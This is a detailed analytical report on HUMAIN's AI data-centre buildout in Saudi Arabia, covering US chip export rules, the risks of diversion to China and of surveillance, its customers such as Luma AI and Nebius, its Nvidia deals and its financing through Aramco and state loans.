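The war between the United States and Iran adds to the uncertainty. Hancock reported that HUMAIN told Bloomberg in early September that its timeline was on track despite the war. This appears to refer to its whole building programme (1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034), and it does not show that the AMD phase is on schedule. The AMD project had already fallen behind its 2025 dates, so HUMAIN can only be on track against a later plan.

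The war could delay construction even if no Saudi data centre is damaged. GPUs are valuable enough to fly in, but transformers, generators and large cooling machines usually come by sea. At the end of August, a US blockade was preventing Iran from importing petrol, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Fighting or naval restrictions in the Gulf can also delay other ships and make them more expensive to insure. Saudi Arabia can use its Red Sea ports instead, which favours Oxagon, but equipment for Riyadh would then have a long overland journey. Lenders and foreign customers may also hesitate to put billions of dollars of equipment, or their most important software, within range of Iranian missiles.

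HUMAIN's contracts are stronger evidence than its assurance to Bloomberg. Between late August and mid-October 2026, it enlarged the Al-Moammar order, started work at Oxagon, chose contractors for two other projects and invited bids for Al-Saad. The war had evidently not stopped HUMAIN from commissioning new buildings, but may have made them slower or more expensive to complete.

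## US permission to export AI chips to HUMAIN

AMD needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship its AI chips to Saudi Arabia, and so does any company that sells servers containing them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications and can attach conditions. In November 2025 the department approved a limited quantity of chips for HUMAIN, probably enough for the live cluster but far too few for the 250 MW planned from 2027.

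### How the rules measure a chip

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Multiplying by the number of bits roughly offsets the higher speeds that chips reach on shorter numbers. If a chip works at several precisions, its TPP is the highest result.

The MI355X does about 10,100 trillion operations per second at both 4 and 6 bits, which gives a TPP of 40,400 at 4 bits and 60,600 at 6 bits. Its rating is the higher figure, whether or not customers use 6-bit numbers.

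The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above it at 4,992, and the MI355X has more than twelve times the threshold. The rules also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they pack that performance into a small area, so that manufacturers can't avoid the rules by dividing one large chip into several small ones.

### From country caps to individual approvals

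The first of these controls, in October 2022, targeted China. They applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for Chinese customers. New rules took effect in November 2023 and dropped the link-speed test. They also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies based in China, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

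The 2023 rules covered Saudi Arabia through the country groups that BIS uses to sort destinations by risk. Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. China is in D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo.

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three categories, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Saudi Arabia was in the middle category, where the standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country. If the 13,000 GPUs that HUMAIN expected to deploy in 2026 are MI355X chips, they would have used almost all of the cap. Data centre operators could apply for a special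 status with higher limits.

In May 2025, the month of AMD's first agreement with HUMAIN, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It then negotiated with Gulf governments and approved individual buyers.

The rules in force in December 2026 date from 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It also restores the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters therefore need a licence to send AI chips to Saudi Arabia, but the country no longer has a fixed cap. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

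### The approval of 19 November 2025

On the day AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced their joint venture, the US government authorised chip exports to HUMAIN and to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Each may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security monitors whether they do.

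The department did not publish those requirements. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute who supports the exports, called on it in January 2026 to publish standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries. He also wanted a set time between approval and delivery. Delays are expensive because AI chips lose value quickly.

The statement doesn't mention AMD, so it leaves unclear whether the approval covers the MI355X cluster. The word "equivalent" suggests chips from other makers count. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also described the limit as an amount of computing power. G42 said its own approval would support work with AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras as well as Nvidia, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. HUMAIN received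 the same terms as G42, so it could presumably use its allowance for AMD chips too.

Most likely, AMD has its own export licence and its shipments count towards HUMAIN's limit of 35,000. But US law keeps licence applications confidential, and AMD could have obtained a separate permission outside that limit.

A third possibility is that BIS was not enforcing the licence requirement for HUMAIN when AMD shipped the chips. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that its non-enforcement policy covered destination-based licences unless the buyer or its parent company was based in Macau or a D:5 country. Read literally, this policy would have exempted a Saudi buyer. But Washington approved a fixed quantity for HUMAIN, which seems unnecessary if HUMAIN was exempt, so AMD probably did not rely on this reading.

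### How many AMD chips equal 35,000 GB300s

The Commerce Department gave no conversion between Nvidia and AMD chips in its statement, so the following estimate uses the manufacturers' approximate peak speeds and counts each GB300 as one GPU.

| TPP per GPU | GB300 | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 bits | 60,000 | 40,400 | 160,000 |
| At 6 bits | 30,000 | 60,600 | 120,000 |
| At 8 bits | 40,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
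| Rating (the highest) | 60,000 | 60,600 | 160,000 |

HUMAIN's limit is therefore 35,000 × 60,000, or 2.1 billion TPP. That equals the combined TPP of about 34,700 AMD MI355X chips or 13,100 MI455X chips, the GPUs used in the Helios rack.

The department may measure equivalence in some other way, so it is worth checking how much the choice matters.

| Basis for comparison | MI355X equal to 35,000 GB300s | MI455X equal to 35,000 GB300s |
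|---|---|---|
| TPP | 34,700 | 13,100 |
| 4-bit speed | 52,000 | 13,100 |
| 8-bit speed | 35,000 | 8,750 |
| Memory bandwidth | 35,000 | 12,000 |

The 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026 fit under the limit however it is measured. If all of them are MI355X chips, they would use about 38% of it by TPP.

The next phase would exceed the US export limit. The 13,100 MI455X chips allowed under the limit would fill 182 Helios racks, which draw up to 45 MW. A full 250 MW would hold an estimated 46,000 to 73,000 of these GPUs, or 3.5 to 5.6 times the limit. Soliman puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, so 250 MW would need 125,000, about 3.6 times the 35,000 that HUMAIN may buy.

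The allowance could be twice as large, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs and a CPU. If the department meant 35,000 modules, HUMAIN could buy about 26,000 MI455X chips, which is still only 36% to 57% of what the full phase would hold.

HUMAIN has less of the allowance left than these figures show, because the live cluster has probably used part of it and HUMAIN's Nvidia chips would also count towards it. Deducting 13,000 MI355X chips would leave an allowance of about 8,200 MI455X chips, enough to fill 114 racks drawing 28 MW.

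The partners could therefore start the phase in 2027 under the existing approval, but would need a much larger approval to finish it. The department said in the same statement that it would continue to support exports to Saudi Arabia. It may have approved more exports since then without announcing them.

### The UAE's better terms

Saudi Arabia and the UAE no longer have the same status under US export controls. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, a group of close US partners. Its stated reasons included the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive technology (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026), its role in the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026).

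Under the UAE's A:5 status, only the Emirati government and approved companies can buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI. If BIS gave Saudi Arabia the same terms, HUMAIN would have to be on the approved list to buy the chips for the 250 MW without a new licence for each increase.

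Soliman, who is also a director at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, believes Gulf AI companies are looking for outside investors partly because they want such access. He told Hancock that outside capital, and possibly an American majority, would help G42 keep its access to US chips. He thinks HUMAIN is preparing for a similar arrangement.

The evidence for G42 is fairly good, because its exemption lasts only until 2027 unless it changes its structure, and its executives have held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. American ownership also matters elsewhere in the rules. Since November 2026 exporters have needed licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but generally not when the buyer's ultimate parent is in the United States.

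The argument is weaker for HUMAIN because the Public Investment Fund remains its majority owner, and a few minority investors would not make it an American company. AMD and Cisco hold only minority stakes in the joint venture, so it wouldn't have an American parent either. American shareholders could still reassure US officials by demanding audits and asking about customers. HUMAIN also has reason to seek investors simply because it needs money to build.

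The UAE decision drew objections in Congress. BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. A later administration or Congress could take a stricter view of exports to the Gulf, including to HUMAIN.

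### The dispute over exports to the Gulf

Supporters argue that the exports tie the Gulf to American technology. Soliman expects US cloud companies and AI labs to serve Asia and Africa from approved Gulf data centres, and he expects other countries to follow the same model instead of buying from China. The Saudi project fits this argument because the joint venture has committed to AMD and Cisco, and a building designed for Helios racks is expensive to convert to another system.

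How much the United States gains from allowing the exports depends on what HUMAIN would otherwise have bought. If Chinese companies could supply comparable chips in quantity, refusing a licence would give them the sale. If they couldn't, HUMAIN would have little choice but to wait, and the US government could demand stricter conditions without losing the sale.

Soliman also argues that the United States must add computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China. This argument holds if American projects are short of electricity or money and the Gulf has both. But if chips are in short supply, each GPU sent to Riyadh leaves one fewer for American data centres. For China, the US government addressed this problem with a January 2026 rule that requires exporters of certain chips to certify that the sale won't delay American orders (Federal Register, 2026). The Commerce Department did not say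 whether HUMAIN's approval has a similar condition.

The United States might not be able to use computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, even if that capacity adds to the world's total. HUMAIN would control the machines, and Saudi and American interests could diverge in a crisis.

#### Diversion to China

Critics' most concrete fear is that China will end up using chips sold to the Gulf. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The case doesn't involve HUMAIN or AMD, but it shows why officials doubt that a buyer's assurances are enough.

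Chips are harder to smuggle out of a working cluster than out of a warehouse. The MI355X servers are heavy, need liquid cooling and are connected to one network, so an operator would notice if many went missing. Inspectors can also count them. But the operator itself might be involved in the smuggling, which is why the unpublished reporting requirements matter.

A Chinese company could also rent the chips without moving them. Until November 2026, US export controls generally did not prevent this. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). During the Saudi cluster's first months of operation, any barrier to Chinese customers would therefore have had to come from the conditions of the US approval or from HUMAIN itself.

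The November rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to obtain a licence if they provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A single Chinese tenant could rent at most 24 of HUMAIN's eight-GPU MI355X servers without exceeding that limit. One Helios rack, at 11.5 million TPP, would be just under it. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

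This rule reduces the risk but depends on the operator knowing its customers. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary, or spread its work over several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit in each. BIS requires operators to investigate who owns or controls their customers, but it cannot easily check every rental contract abroad.

BIS named Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia's absence from the list does not show that BIS considers its risk lower, because the list adds countries to which exports did not already need a licence, and exports to Saudi Arabia already did.

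US policy towards China itself is also less strict than this debate may suggest. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China, and Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) appeared the day after it took effect. But the rule allows such approval only for chips below 21,000 TPP, about a third of the MI355X's rating, so Saudi Arabia could still be a route to hardware that China cannot buy directly.

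#### Theft of models

A foreign data centre may also hold valuable AI models. A thief can copy the file containing a model's parameters, also called its weights, and even a trillion of them can fit on a portable drive. Anyone who obtained the file could run the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying to train it.

Encryption protects a model's parameters in storage and on the network, but the GPUs need them decrypted while the model is running, so the operator must also prevent its own staff from reading the machines' memory. Some processors can isolate that memory, but HUMAIN has not described such protection for its cluster.

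The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights. BIS removed that control in November 2026, so protecting weights from theft depends more on developers and the conditions of individual licences. An American lab can also keep its best models out of Saudi Arabia. Theft isn't a concern for models whose weights anyone can download.

#### Computing under an authoritarian government

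Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and its crown prince chairs HUMAIN. Critics worry that the state could demand customers' data or use the machines to monitor its citizens. A language model can sort through far more messages than officials could read.

The concern has a basis in past cases. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. The case involved access to information about critics of the Saudi government. The same year, a Saudi appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at a British university, to 34 years in prison over her Twitter posts, though courts later reduced the sentence.

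One reply is that the Saudi state doesn't need 13,000 GPUs for surveillance, because it could do a great deal with a few servers or with older chips it already has. Refusing the exports would therefore do little to prevent abuse, and Saudi Arabia might turn to suppliers that impose no conditions. But a large local cloud would make surveillance cheaper and bring more private companies' data within reach of the Saudi authorities. HUMAIN has not named the cluster's customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include security agencies.

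The Commerce Department mentioned only security and reporting conditions. It could require HUMAIN to refuse certain uses, such as tracking dissidents, but inspectors would find compliance harder to verify than the number of chips. They would have to examine what customers run, which would conflict with the privacy HUMAIN is selling.

### How sovereign the platform is

Under US export rules, customers still have most of the control that the companies promise them. A Saudi bank, for example, can store its data in the kingdom and adapt a freely available model without US government permission.

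US export rules limit whom HUMAIN can serve. It would need an American licence to rent 25 MI355X servers to a Chinese company, even though the servers are in Saudi Arabia and neither company is American. The requirement also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already owns.

The US government has the most influence over the project's growth. If it stopped issuing licences in 2028, the installed GPUs would keep running, and HUMAIN could continue to use and modify its copy of ROCm because the source code is public. But HUMAIN would struggle to replace broken chips. If 5% failed permanently each year, a stock of 13,000 GPUs would shrink to about 10,000 in five years. Meanwhile, competitors elsewhere would be buying newer chips, and HUMAIN would have to lower its prices to keep its customers.

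Most countries would face a similar problem, since very few can make advanced AI chips. HUMAIN could reduce it by storing spare parts and making sure its customers' software also runs on other hardware. Buying from China would make HUMAIN less dependent on the US government, but it would then depend on the Chinese government too and could lose access to American chips.

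## HUMAIN's customers, its Nvidia purchases and its finances

In August 2026, AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN claimed "strong customer demand" for their computing. The only customer they have named for the AMD systems is Luma AI, a video-generation startup that agreed in 2025 to take the joint venture's first 100 MW. HUMAIN and AMD have both invested in Luma AI.

### Luma AI and the circular flow of money

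HUMAIN led a $900 million funding round for Luma, and AMD's investment arm, AMD Ventures, took a significant part, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD. The investment and Luma's promise to become a HUMAIN customer belonged to one partnership. The money can therefore travel in a circle:

1. HUMAIN, AMD and other investors pay $900 million for new shares in Luma.
2. Luma spends part of that cash on renting GPUs from HUMAIN or the joint venture.
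3. The venture buys processors from AMD and switches from Cisco. It has to pay for them before Luma's rent starts, but a signed tenant makes it easier to borrow the money.
4. AMD records the sale as revenue. As a shareholder in the venture, it also gets a share of any profit on Luma's rent.

Latham & Watkins does not break down the $900 million, so the $400 million in this example is hypothetical. If HUMAIN invested $400 million in Luma and Luma spent the same amount on HUMAIN's GPUs, HUMAIN could report $400 million of revenue without gaining any cash. In effect, it would have exchanged computing time for Luma shares. HUMAIN would benefit if the shares rose, but if Luma failed, HUMAIN would have provided the computing for nothing.

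This makes the Luma contract weak evidence of demand, because Luma may have picked HUMAIN for the funding that came with the offer rather than for competitive prices and service. The same money can also appear in three announcements, as Luma's funding, HUMAIN's rental income and AMD's sales. If Luma went bankrupt, HUMAIN would lose both its investment and a customer. Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers suffered similar double losses around 2000, after lending customers the money to buy their products.

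The investors have a reasonable case. A company that trains video models needs a great deal of computing before it has much revenue, and shares may be all it can offer in return. An early tenant also makes a new data centre less risky for lenders. Andreessen Horowitz, Amplify Partners and Matrix Partners, which are venture capital firms rather than chip suppliers, joined the same round. They already owned shares in Luma, which gave them a reason to support its valuation, but they also put in more money. The circular arrangement is harmless if people eventually pay Luma enough for its videos to cover the rent.

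By Epoch AI's estimates, 100 MW of capacity costs $3 billion to $3.8 billion. Recovering that over five years would take $600 million to $760 million a year, before electricity and profit. If Luma spent its entire $900 million on rent at that rate, the money would last 14 to 18 months. Luma could take the capacity in stages, but it would need large sales or further funding rounds to rent all 100 MW for several years. The companies have not published the contract's length.

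HUMAIN intends to make more deals of this kind. It is planning a global venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which Hancock reports will invest only in companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or basing staff in the country. "We don't do passive investments," Tareq Amin said. If the fund goes ahead, a growing list of customers will be weak evidence of demand unless HUMAIN discloses which of them it has funded.

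### Luma, the live cluster and Project Halo

There is no public evidence that Luma uses the live MI355X cluster. Luma could be renting some of those GPUs while it waits for the newer MI450s, but the cluster could not fulfil the contract, which is for 100 MW of MI450s. Even with all 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026, the live cluster would need less than 50 MW.

The status of Luma's contract has been unclear since the companies stopped mentioning the 100 MW phase. If they moved Luma to the 250 MW phase, it would take 40% of the full capacity. If the contract has lapsed, the joint venture has no publicly known customer.

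The law firm Latham & Watkins says Luma will become a customer "as HUMAIN builds Project Halo", a 2 GW cluster in Saudi Arabia. That wording does not commit Luma to renting all 2 GW. Reuters reported the 100 MW contract without mentioning Halo, and Latham & Watkins does not mention the 100 MW, but they are probably describing the same commitment. If so, the 100 MW would have been the first 5% of Halo.

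Halo's 2 GW is twice the joint venture's 1 GW maximum for 2030, so the venture could supply at most half of it by then. The rest would have to come from a later expansion or other suppliers. Neither source gives a completion date. Adding the two capacities together would probably count some machines twice.

### The purchases from Nvidia

AMD's exclusive position covers only the joint venture, and HUMAIN has been buying from Nvidia since its first week. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that HUMAIN would use Nvidia GPUs to build up to 500 MW over five years, the same size and period as the AMD agreement. In November, HUMAIN (2025) raised the plan to up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

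The expansion of October 2026 is much smaller and more specific. It would add up to 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown, which it takes from The National:

- 14 MW of Blackwell B300 systems, about 6,000 GPUs, starting in the last quarter of 2026.
- 50 MW of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, for an unnamed US customer by June 2027.
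- 20 MW of Vera Rubin for HUMAIN's own cloud service in July or August 2027.

Both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements, and HUMAIN did not publish the value of the deal. If the projects keep to these dates, the Nvidia systems will arrive before or at about the same time as the first part of the joint venture's 250 MW.

Some of the 84 MW may not be new. At the end of August, HUMAIN already planned to expand its Nvidia cloud to roughly 35 MW by mid-2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. The B300 systems and HUMAIN's share of the Vera Rubin systems total 34 MW, so the October announcement may have repeated that plan and added the American customer.

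That customer would be the best evidence so far that foreign companies want Saudi computing on a large scale. But the deal is not final, and the customer has not been named, so outsiders cannot check whether HUMAIN has invested in this customer too.

HUMAIN's Nvidia purchases also compete with its AMD purchases for US export permission. Its known limit is the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and 13,000 AMD GPUs already total 40,000, and each Vera Rubin GPU would count as more than one GB300 because it is faster. HUMAIN therefore needs a larger allowance even before the joint venture's next phase, unless the US customer has its own licence or the US government has approved more chips without announcing it.

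HUMAIN has published more about the use of its Nvidia cloud than about the AMD cluster. It reported that customers were using over 90% of the Nvidia capacity. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce, one of the first customers, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. These are real uses, but the ministry is part of the government that controls HUMAIN. The size of the Nvidia cluster is not given, so 90% of it could be a small amount of computing, and some of that may be HUMAIN's own work on models such as ALLAM.

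Middle East AI News writes that HUMAIN has launched every cluster so far with large customer agreements in place. No such agreement is public for the AMD cluster.

### Nebius, xAI and the other partners

Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed only a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, part of the Neom development, although Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) calls it a customer in its headline. The 50 MW would be half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

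Arab News reports that the Oxagon site will open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, while NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the first 100 MW. Both can be true if a small part of the site opens before the full 100 MW is available.

Nebius runs its own cloud, so it may want only the building and power and bring its own GPUs. In that case, the deal would show demand for Saudi data centres, but not for AMD's chips or HUMAIN's service. HUMAIN would earn less per megawatt, but would not have to buy the machines or bear the risk that they become outdated.

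HUMAIN's largest planned customer, at 500 MW, is Elon Musk's AI company xAI. HUMAIN announced its partnership with xAI in the same release as the 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, so the xAI site will probably use Nvidia chips, which may count towards the 600,000.

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips with HUMAIN, including Nvidia's GB300 and Amazon's own Trainium (Amazon, *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure*, 2025). By 2026 the companies had a nearer-term target of up to 50 MW by 2028. That would power about 15,000 GPUs that each draw as much as a GB300, a tenth of the planned maximum. Fortune (2025) also lists 200 MW of chips from Qualcomm, starting in 2026, and a partnership with Groq.

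| Supplier | Size | Date | Customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco, MI355X | 13,000 AMD GPUs planned for 2026 | Live since August 2026 | None named | Running, number of GPUs undisclosed |
| AMD and Cisco, joint venture | Up to 250 MW, then up to 1 GW | From late 2027, and by 2030 | Luma AI, for the original first 100 MW | Planned |
| Nvidia, HUMAIN cloud | Size undisclosed | Live since August 2026 | Ministry of Commerce and others | Running |
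| Nvidia, B300 | 14 MW | From late 2026 | None named | Planned |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin | 50 MW | June 2027 | Unnamed US company | Awaiting final agreement |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin | 20 MW | July or August 2027 | HUMAIN's cloud | Awaiting final agreement |
| Probably Nvidia | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | xAI | Planned |
| Nvidia and AWS | Up to 150,000 chips | First 50 MW by 2028 | AWS and its customers | Planned |
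| Qualcomm | 200 MW | From 2026 | Adobe | First customer announced |
| Not stated, Oxagon | Up to 50 MW | Late 2027 or 2028 | Nebius | Preliminary agreement |

The AMD venture has the largest capacity target in the table, but HUMAIN's other projects have more named customers. Some customers who want Nvidia's chips might use AMD's instead, mostly those with little software to convert.

### The joint venture's share of HUMAIN's target

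In early September 2026, HUMAIN was still aiming for 1.9 GW in Saudi Arabia by 2030. If the joint venture reached its full 1 GW, it would supply 53% of that. The 250 MW phase alone would supply 13%.

HUMAIN has since raised the target to 3 GW by 2030, according to the announcement made when the oil company Saudi Aramco bought into HUMAIN at the start of November (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The joint venture's 1 GW would be a third of this, and the 250 MW about 8%.

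The announcement does not explain the increase. Aramco may have brought computing capacity or plans of its own, or HUMAIN may have expanded its plans. HUMAIN may also have switched from counting only the power for computing equipment to counting power for the whole facility. By Epoch AI's default factor for most operators, 1.9 GW of computing equipment needs about 2.7 GW for the whole facility, so that switch would account for most of the difference.

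HUMAIN's announced plans exceed its old target. AMD's 1 GW, Nvidia's original 500 MW, xAI's 500 MW and Qualcomm's 200 MW total 2.2 GW, excluding AWS and the rest of Halo. Either some of these plans overlap, or HUMAIN expected some of them to fall short of their maximum. The same plans would fall 0.8 GW short of the new target. The rest of Halo could cover that gap if HUMAIN finished it by 2030.

### Who pays

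HUMAIN has depended mainly on PIF for money. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF now wants its companies to rely less on state money. HUMAIN has therefore been looking for other sources.

| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Can it pay for AMD systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | About $2.6 billion in cash, plus assets | Deal closed, cash due during 2026 | Yes, as far as the published terms show |
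| National Infrastructure Fund, GPU loan | Up to $293 million | Signed, amount drawn undisclosed | Possibly, no GPU brand stated |
| National Infrastructure Fund, power loan | Up to $373 million | Signed, amount drawn undisclosed | Not for chips, but it could connect an AMD site |
| Data-centre fund | $2.5 billion | Proposed | Unknown |
| Stock market listing | Unknown | Intended by 2029 | Probably too late for the 2027 phase |

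#### Aramco's 49%

Aramco and PIF closed their deal on 1 November 2026, about a year after they announced it, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). PIF keeps 51% of HUMAIN. Aramco pays the $2.6 billion into HUMAIN, not to PIF, so HUMAIN can spend it on building. Based on the cash alone, HUMAIN would be worth about $5.3 billion. Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets of undisclosed value, so the deal implies a higher valuation.

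The Saudi state also controls Aramco, so HUMAIN has found a second state investor but not yet a private one. Nor does the deal bring in American owners who might help with access to US chips.

Aramco expects to use HUMAIN's computing in its oil and gas operations, which would make it another customer that owns part of its supplier. Unlike Luma, it can pay with income from an established business. Its use would be better evidence than Luma's that the computing is useful, though as a shareholder it may prefer HUMAIN even when another cloud is cheaper.

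#### The infrastructure loans

The National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra, signed two loan agreements with HUMAIN on 8 November. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes them as the first under Infra's programme for AI data centres. They follow a January framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 MW. That framework was not binding, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post. The joint venture's next phase is also 250 MW, but neither article connects the two.

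The smaller loan pays for GPUs with about 25 MW of IT power. This is close to both the 26 to 32 MW estimated for the computing equipment of 13,000 MI355X GPUs and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for HUMAIN's cloud. The loan comes to $11.7 million per MW. Subtracting HUMAIN's building cost of about $10 million per MW from Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per MW leaves $28 million per MW for the machines, so the loan would cover roughly 40% of their cost.

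The larger loan pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of IT power. This infrastructure costs only about $0.4 million per MW, because wires and transformers are cheap compared with GPUs. But they take a long time to get, and Nexithon Technologies argues that it makes sense to pay for them first. HUMAIN risks ending up with a connection for 1 GW and tenants for much less.

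Projects in Infra's programme must have at least 10 MW of IT power and aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or better. By the time the financing closes, customers must have signed for at least half the capacity or be in advanced negotiations. An AMD site could meet the technical conditions. A contract like Luma's might help it meet the customer requirement, in which case HUMAIN's investment in a startup would help the company borrow from the state.

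Infra has not disclosed any guarantee for the loans, and a shareholder is not normally liable for its company's debts. Nexithon Technologies therefore goes beyond the published facts when it calls Aramco's balance sheet the collateral. The interest rate and repayment period are also undisclosed.

#### The proposed fund and the listing

Hancock reported in September that HUMAIN was also looking for Saudi and foreign investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build data centres. This fund is separate from HUMAIN's planned venture capital fund, which would invest in other companies.

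In October 2025, Amin said he aimed to list HUMAIN's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and he has since begun assembling a team to prepare. A listing would raise money that HUMAIN would not have to repay. Davis expects audited accounts and a public record to make its borrowing cheaper too.

### How far the money goes

Aramco's cash and the two loans total about $3.3 billion, or 34% to 44% of the estimated $7.5 billion to $9.5 billion for the joint venture's 250 MW phase. At the same cost per megawatt, 1.9 GW would require $57 billion to $72 billion, and 3 GW would require $90 billion to $114 billion. The $3.3 billion would cover 3% to 4% of the 3 GW target.

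HUMAIN also has two other contracts to pay for. Nexithon Technologies puts the expanded Al-Moammar data centre contract at more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), and MEED estimates the Al-Saad building contract at $1 billion. Together they come to about $3.3 billion, or about $10 million per MW, so they probably cover the buildings but not the GPUs.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because HUMAIN doesn't have to pay for everything itself or all at once. AMD and Cisco will contribute to the joint venture. Customers such as Nebius may bring their own machines, and developers can pay for buildings and rent them to HUMAIN. One developer, AirTrunk, has signed up for an initial $3 billion campus.

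Borrowing would also reduce the cash the owners need. If lenders paid for 70% of the 250 MW phase, its owners would need $2.3 billion to $2.9 billion, about as much as Aramco's cash. For 3 GW on the same terms, they would need $27 billion to $34 billion. HUMAIN can therefore plausibly finance the next AMD phase if it prioritizes that phase, but the 2030 target depends on large amounts of funding it has not yet announced.

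### Doubts about the order of events and the customers

Davis sees a problem with listing in 2029, because HUMAIN would be "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it" (capex is spending on buildings and equipment). Investors would have to value the company largely on data centres that did not yet exist. HUMAIN could wait until more data centres were earning money, but in the meantime it would need more funding from PIF, Aramco and lenders.

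Lenders for a data centre want signed tenants, and tenants want a reliable opening date, which depends on the building, the grid connection and the export licences. GPUs are the worst part to buy too early because they lose value quickly. HUMAIN can reduce this risk by preparing the land and power first and ordering the chips when customers sign. It has said it holds more than 200 plots for possible data centres, so it can match construction to demand.

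Nexithon Technologies points out that Nebius would fill half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, not half of 3 GW. It also notes that HUMAIN can use some capacity for its own AI work but has not disclosed whether its AI business pays market prices for that capacity.

HUMAIN responds that customers want more computing than it can supply, citing the high use of its Nvidia cloud. Amin told Reuters in 2025 that purchase orders were arriving for some of the joint venture's later capacity, but he named no buyers. HUMAIN told Bloomberg in September 2026 that it was on schedule.

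A prospectus for the listing would normally have to disclose sales to shareholders and affiliated companies, so investors could see how much of HUMAIN's revenue comes from Aramco and startups it has funded. But the partners will have to decide before 2029 whether to buy most of the GPUs for the 250 MW.
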